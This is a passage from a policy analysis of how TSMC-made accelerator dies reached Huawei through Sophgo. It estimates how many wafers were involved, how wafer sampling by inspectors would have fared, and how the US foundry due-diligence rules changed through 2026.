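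On these assumptions, 2.9 million dies would take about 52,000 wafers, and 2 million would take about 36,000.

The reported spending of $500 million provides a rough check on the wafer counts. At $10,000 a wafer, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 3 nm, 52,000 wafers would cost about $520 million, which is close to the reported total. The lower count of 36,000 fits less well, because TSMC would have had to charge about $14,000 a wafer.

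The House Select Committee on China took its $500 million figure from SemiAnalysis, which also published the 2.9 million figure. The two may therefore come from the same calculation, which makes their close match weaker evidence than if they were independent. TSMC must know the true number of wafers, since it sold them.

### How many wafers inspectors would have had to draw

TSMC doesn't publish its 7 nm output either. Suppose it made 100,000 wafers a month, like the reference fab, and filled these orders over 20 months in 2023 and 2024. The total would be 2 million wafers, and the 52,000 that reached Huawei would be 2.6% of them. Inspectors would have needed to sample 116 wafers, or about six a month, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one that went to Huawei.

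The table shows how much the estimated diversion changes if the assumptions are wrong. The smallest estimate is based on a die of 500 square millimetres, a yield of 85% and an output of 150,000 wafers a month. The largest is based on a die of 800 square millimetres, a yield of 50% and an output of 50,000 wafers a month.

| Case | Dies | Working dies per wafer | Wafers | Share of 7 nm output | Sample for 95% detection |
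|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest diversion | 2 million | 94 | 21,000 | 0.7% | 423 |
| Central assumptions, lower count | 2 million | 56 | 36,000 | 1.8% | 168 |
| Central assumptions, higher count | 2.9 million | 56 | 52,000 | 2.6% | 116 |
| Largest diversion | 2.9 million | 32 | 91,000 | 9.1% | 34 |

The first and last rows are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. The implied price per wafer also makes the first row less likely. If $500 million bought only 21,000 wafers, each cost more than $23,000, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for a much newer 3 nm wafer.

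This diversion was so large that even the largest sample in the table is smaller than the 647 wafers a year in the reference case. Inspectors following a plan designed to catch 100,000 accelerators a year would have checked 54 wafers a month. They would have drawn one of the diverted wafers after about three weeks on average, and would have had a 95% chance of doing so in just over two months. By then, about 310,000 dies would have left the fab, roughly a ninth of the eventual total.

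With only 116 checks spread over the 20 months, nearly a third of the dies would have left, on average, before inspectors sampled one.

### Why the wafers would have passed inspection

Comparing sampled wafers with TSMC's records, the most obvious check, would never have detected these chips, because the records listed dies designed by Sophgo and the dies matched the design Sophgo had submitted. Inspectors could have examined all 52,000 wafers under an electron microscope without finding a discrepancy.

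Inspectors would have needed something other than TSMC's records to compare the wafer with. A picture of the die inside a Huawei accelerator would have worked, and they could have obtained one by buying an Ascend 910B and opening it. TechInsights did essentially this, except that it started from the finished product and worked back to the fab. Inspectors may not have needed an Ascend with a TSMC die in it. SMIC was also making the 910B's main compute die, and although the two versions probably differed in their fine details, infrared photographs of both might have shown the same arrangement of large blocks.

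A teardown was possible because Huawei sells its accelerators, but inspectors would have no chips to examine if a state kept them in a guarded data centre. The teardown also came only after Huawei had received at least 2 million dies.

The alternative is a rule based on what the chip can do, whoever designed it. Such a rule would suit an agreement to declare all accelerators better than it would suit export controls. To enforce the export ban, TSMC had to find out that the dies were for Huawei. Inspectors under the agreement would only have to see that a wafer contained accelerator dies and check whether the fab had declared them as accelerators. If Sophgo had described its product as something else, inspectors would probably have found out by sampling 116 wafers.

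If Sophgo had correctly declared an AI accelerator and lied only about who would use it, sampling at the fab would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors would have had to follow the dies to the packaging plant and then to a data centre, and notice that Sophgo's accelerators were missing and Huawei had too many. A register of memory sales might have given them another clue, because it would have shown that somebody in China was preparing to build accelerators on a huge scale. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

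Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find this kind of lie, because every wafer of Sophgo's product had the same design. If inspectors examined one wafer of each product the fab makes, they would be certain to include Sophgo's. They would still need random samples to catch false labels, so a good plan would include both methods.

### The US rule for foundries

The United States responded by changing what a foundry such as TSMC must assume about its customers. Before 2025, a foundry mostly had to look for warning signs, such as a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

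In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, explains why this was too weak. It found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. A contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file, the foundry might struggle to judge the chip's performance.

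Wafer inspectors face these problems too, since a limit on each die's performance is easy to evade unless it accounts for how many dies the finished product could combine. The bureau decided to rely on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which are easier to verify because a foundry always knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

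The resulting foundry due-diligence rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that the US government has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
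- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The thresholds are around 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year and on whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Chinese designers can't become approved or authorised, so Sophgo's word would no longer have been enough. Somebody the US government trusted would have had to count the transistors in the finished chip. None of the three routes involves randomly checking wafers.

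In May 2025 it became unclear whether foundries still had to comply with the rule. Its worldwide licence requirement first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said that month it would not enforce. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July 2026 said the loophole "remains open today". In August, the House Select Committee on China asked the bureau to confirm that the rule still applied, but added that, as far as the committee knew, foundries including TSMC had followed it.

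The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had meanwhile postponed the end of authorised status, a temporary route for designers not yet on the approved list, from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

A new version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the presumption about advanced chips, but leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company can also matter. The bureau is accepting comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

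TSMC used to check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself and accept those below the limit. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that TSMC can no longer do this for the affected customers and has halted their orders at 16 nm and below unless they have a US licence. It will generally offer them only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November.

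The United States now judges these customers' orders largely by the company rather than by the chip. That is simpler to enforce, and it would have stopped Sophgo, which TSMC knew to be Chinese. It would be less effective against a company that hid its Chinese owners or had none. CSIS warned in 2025 that approved companies might be tempted to order chips for Huawei. Eight months after the first version of the rule, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches made at TSMC, and that it had obtained processors made on the more advanced 5 nm process.

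TSMC's new guidance requires closer scrutiny of a customer's parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. These checks depend on documents that a front company would take care to make convincing. A wafer is harder to falsify, but an inspector can't determine from it who will own the chips.
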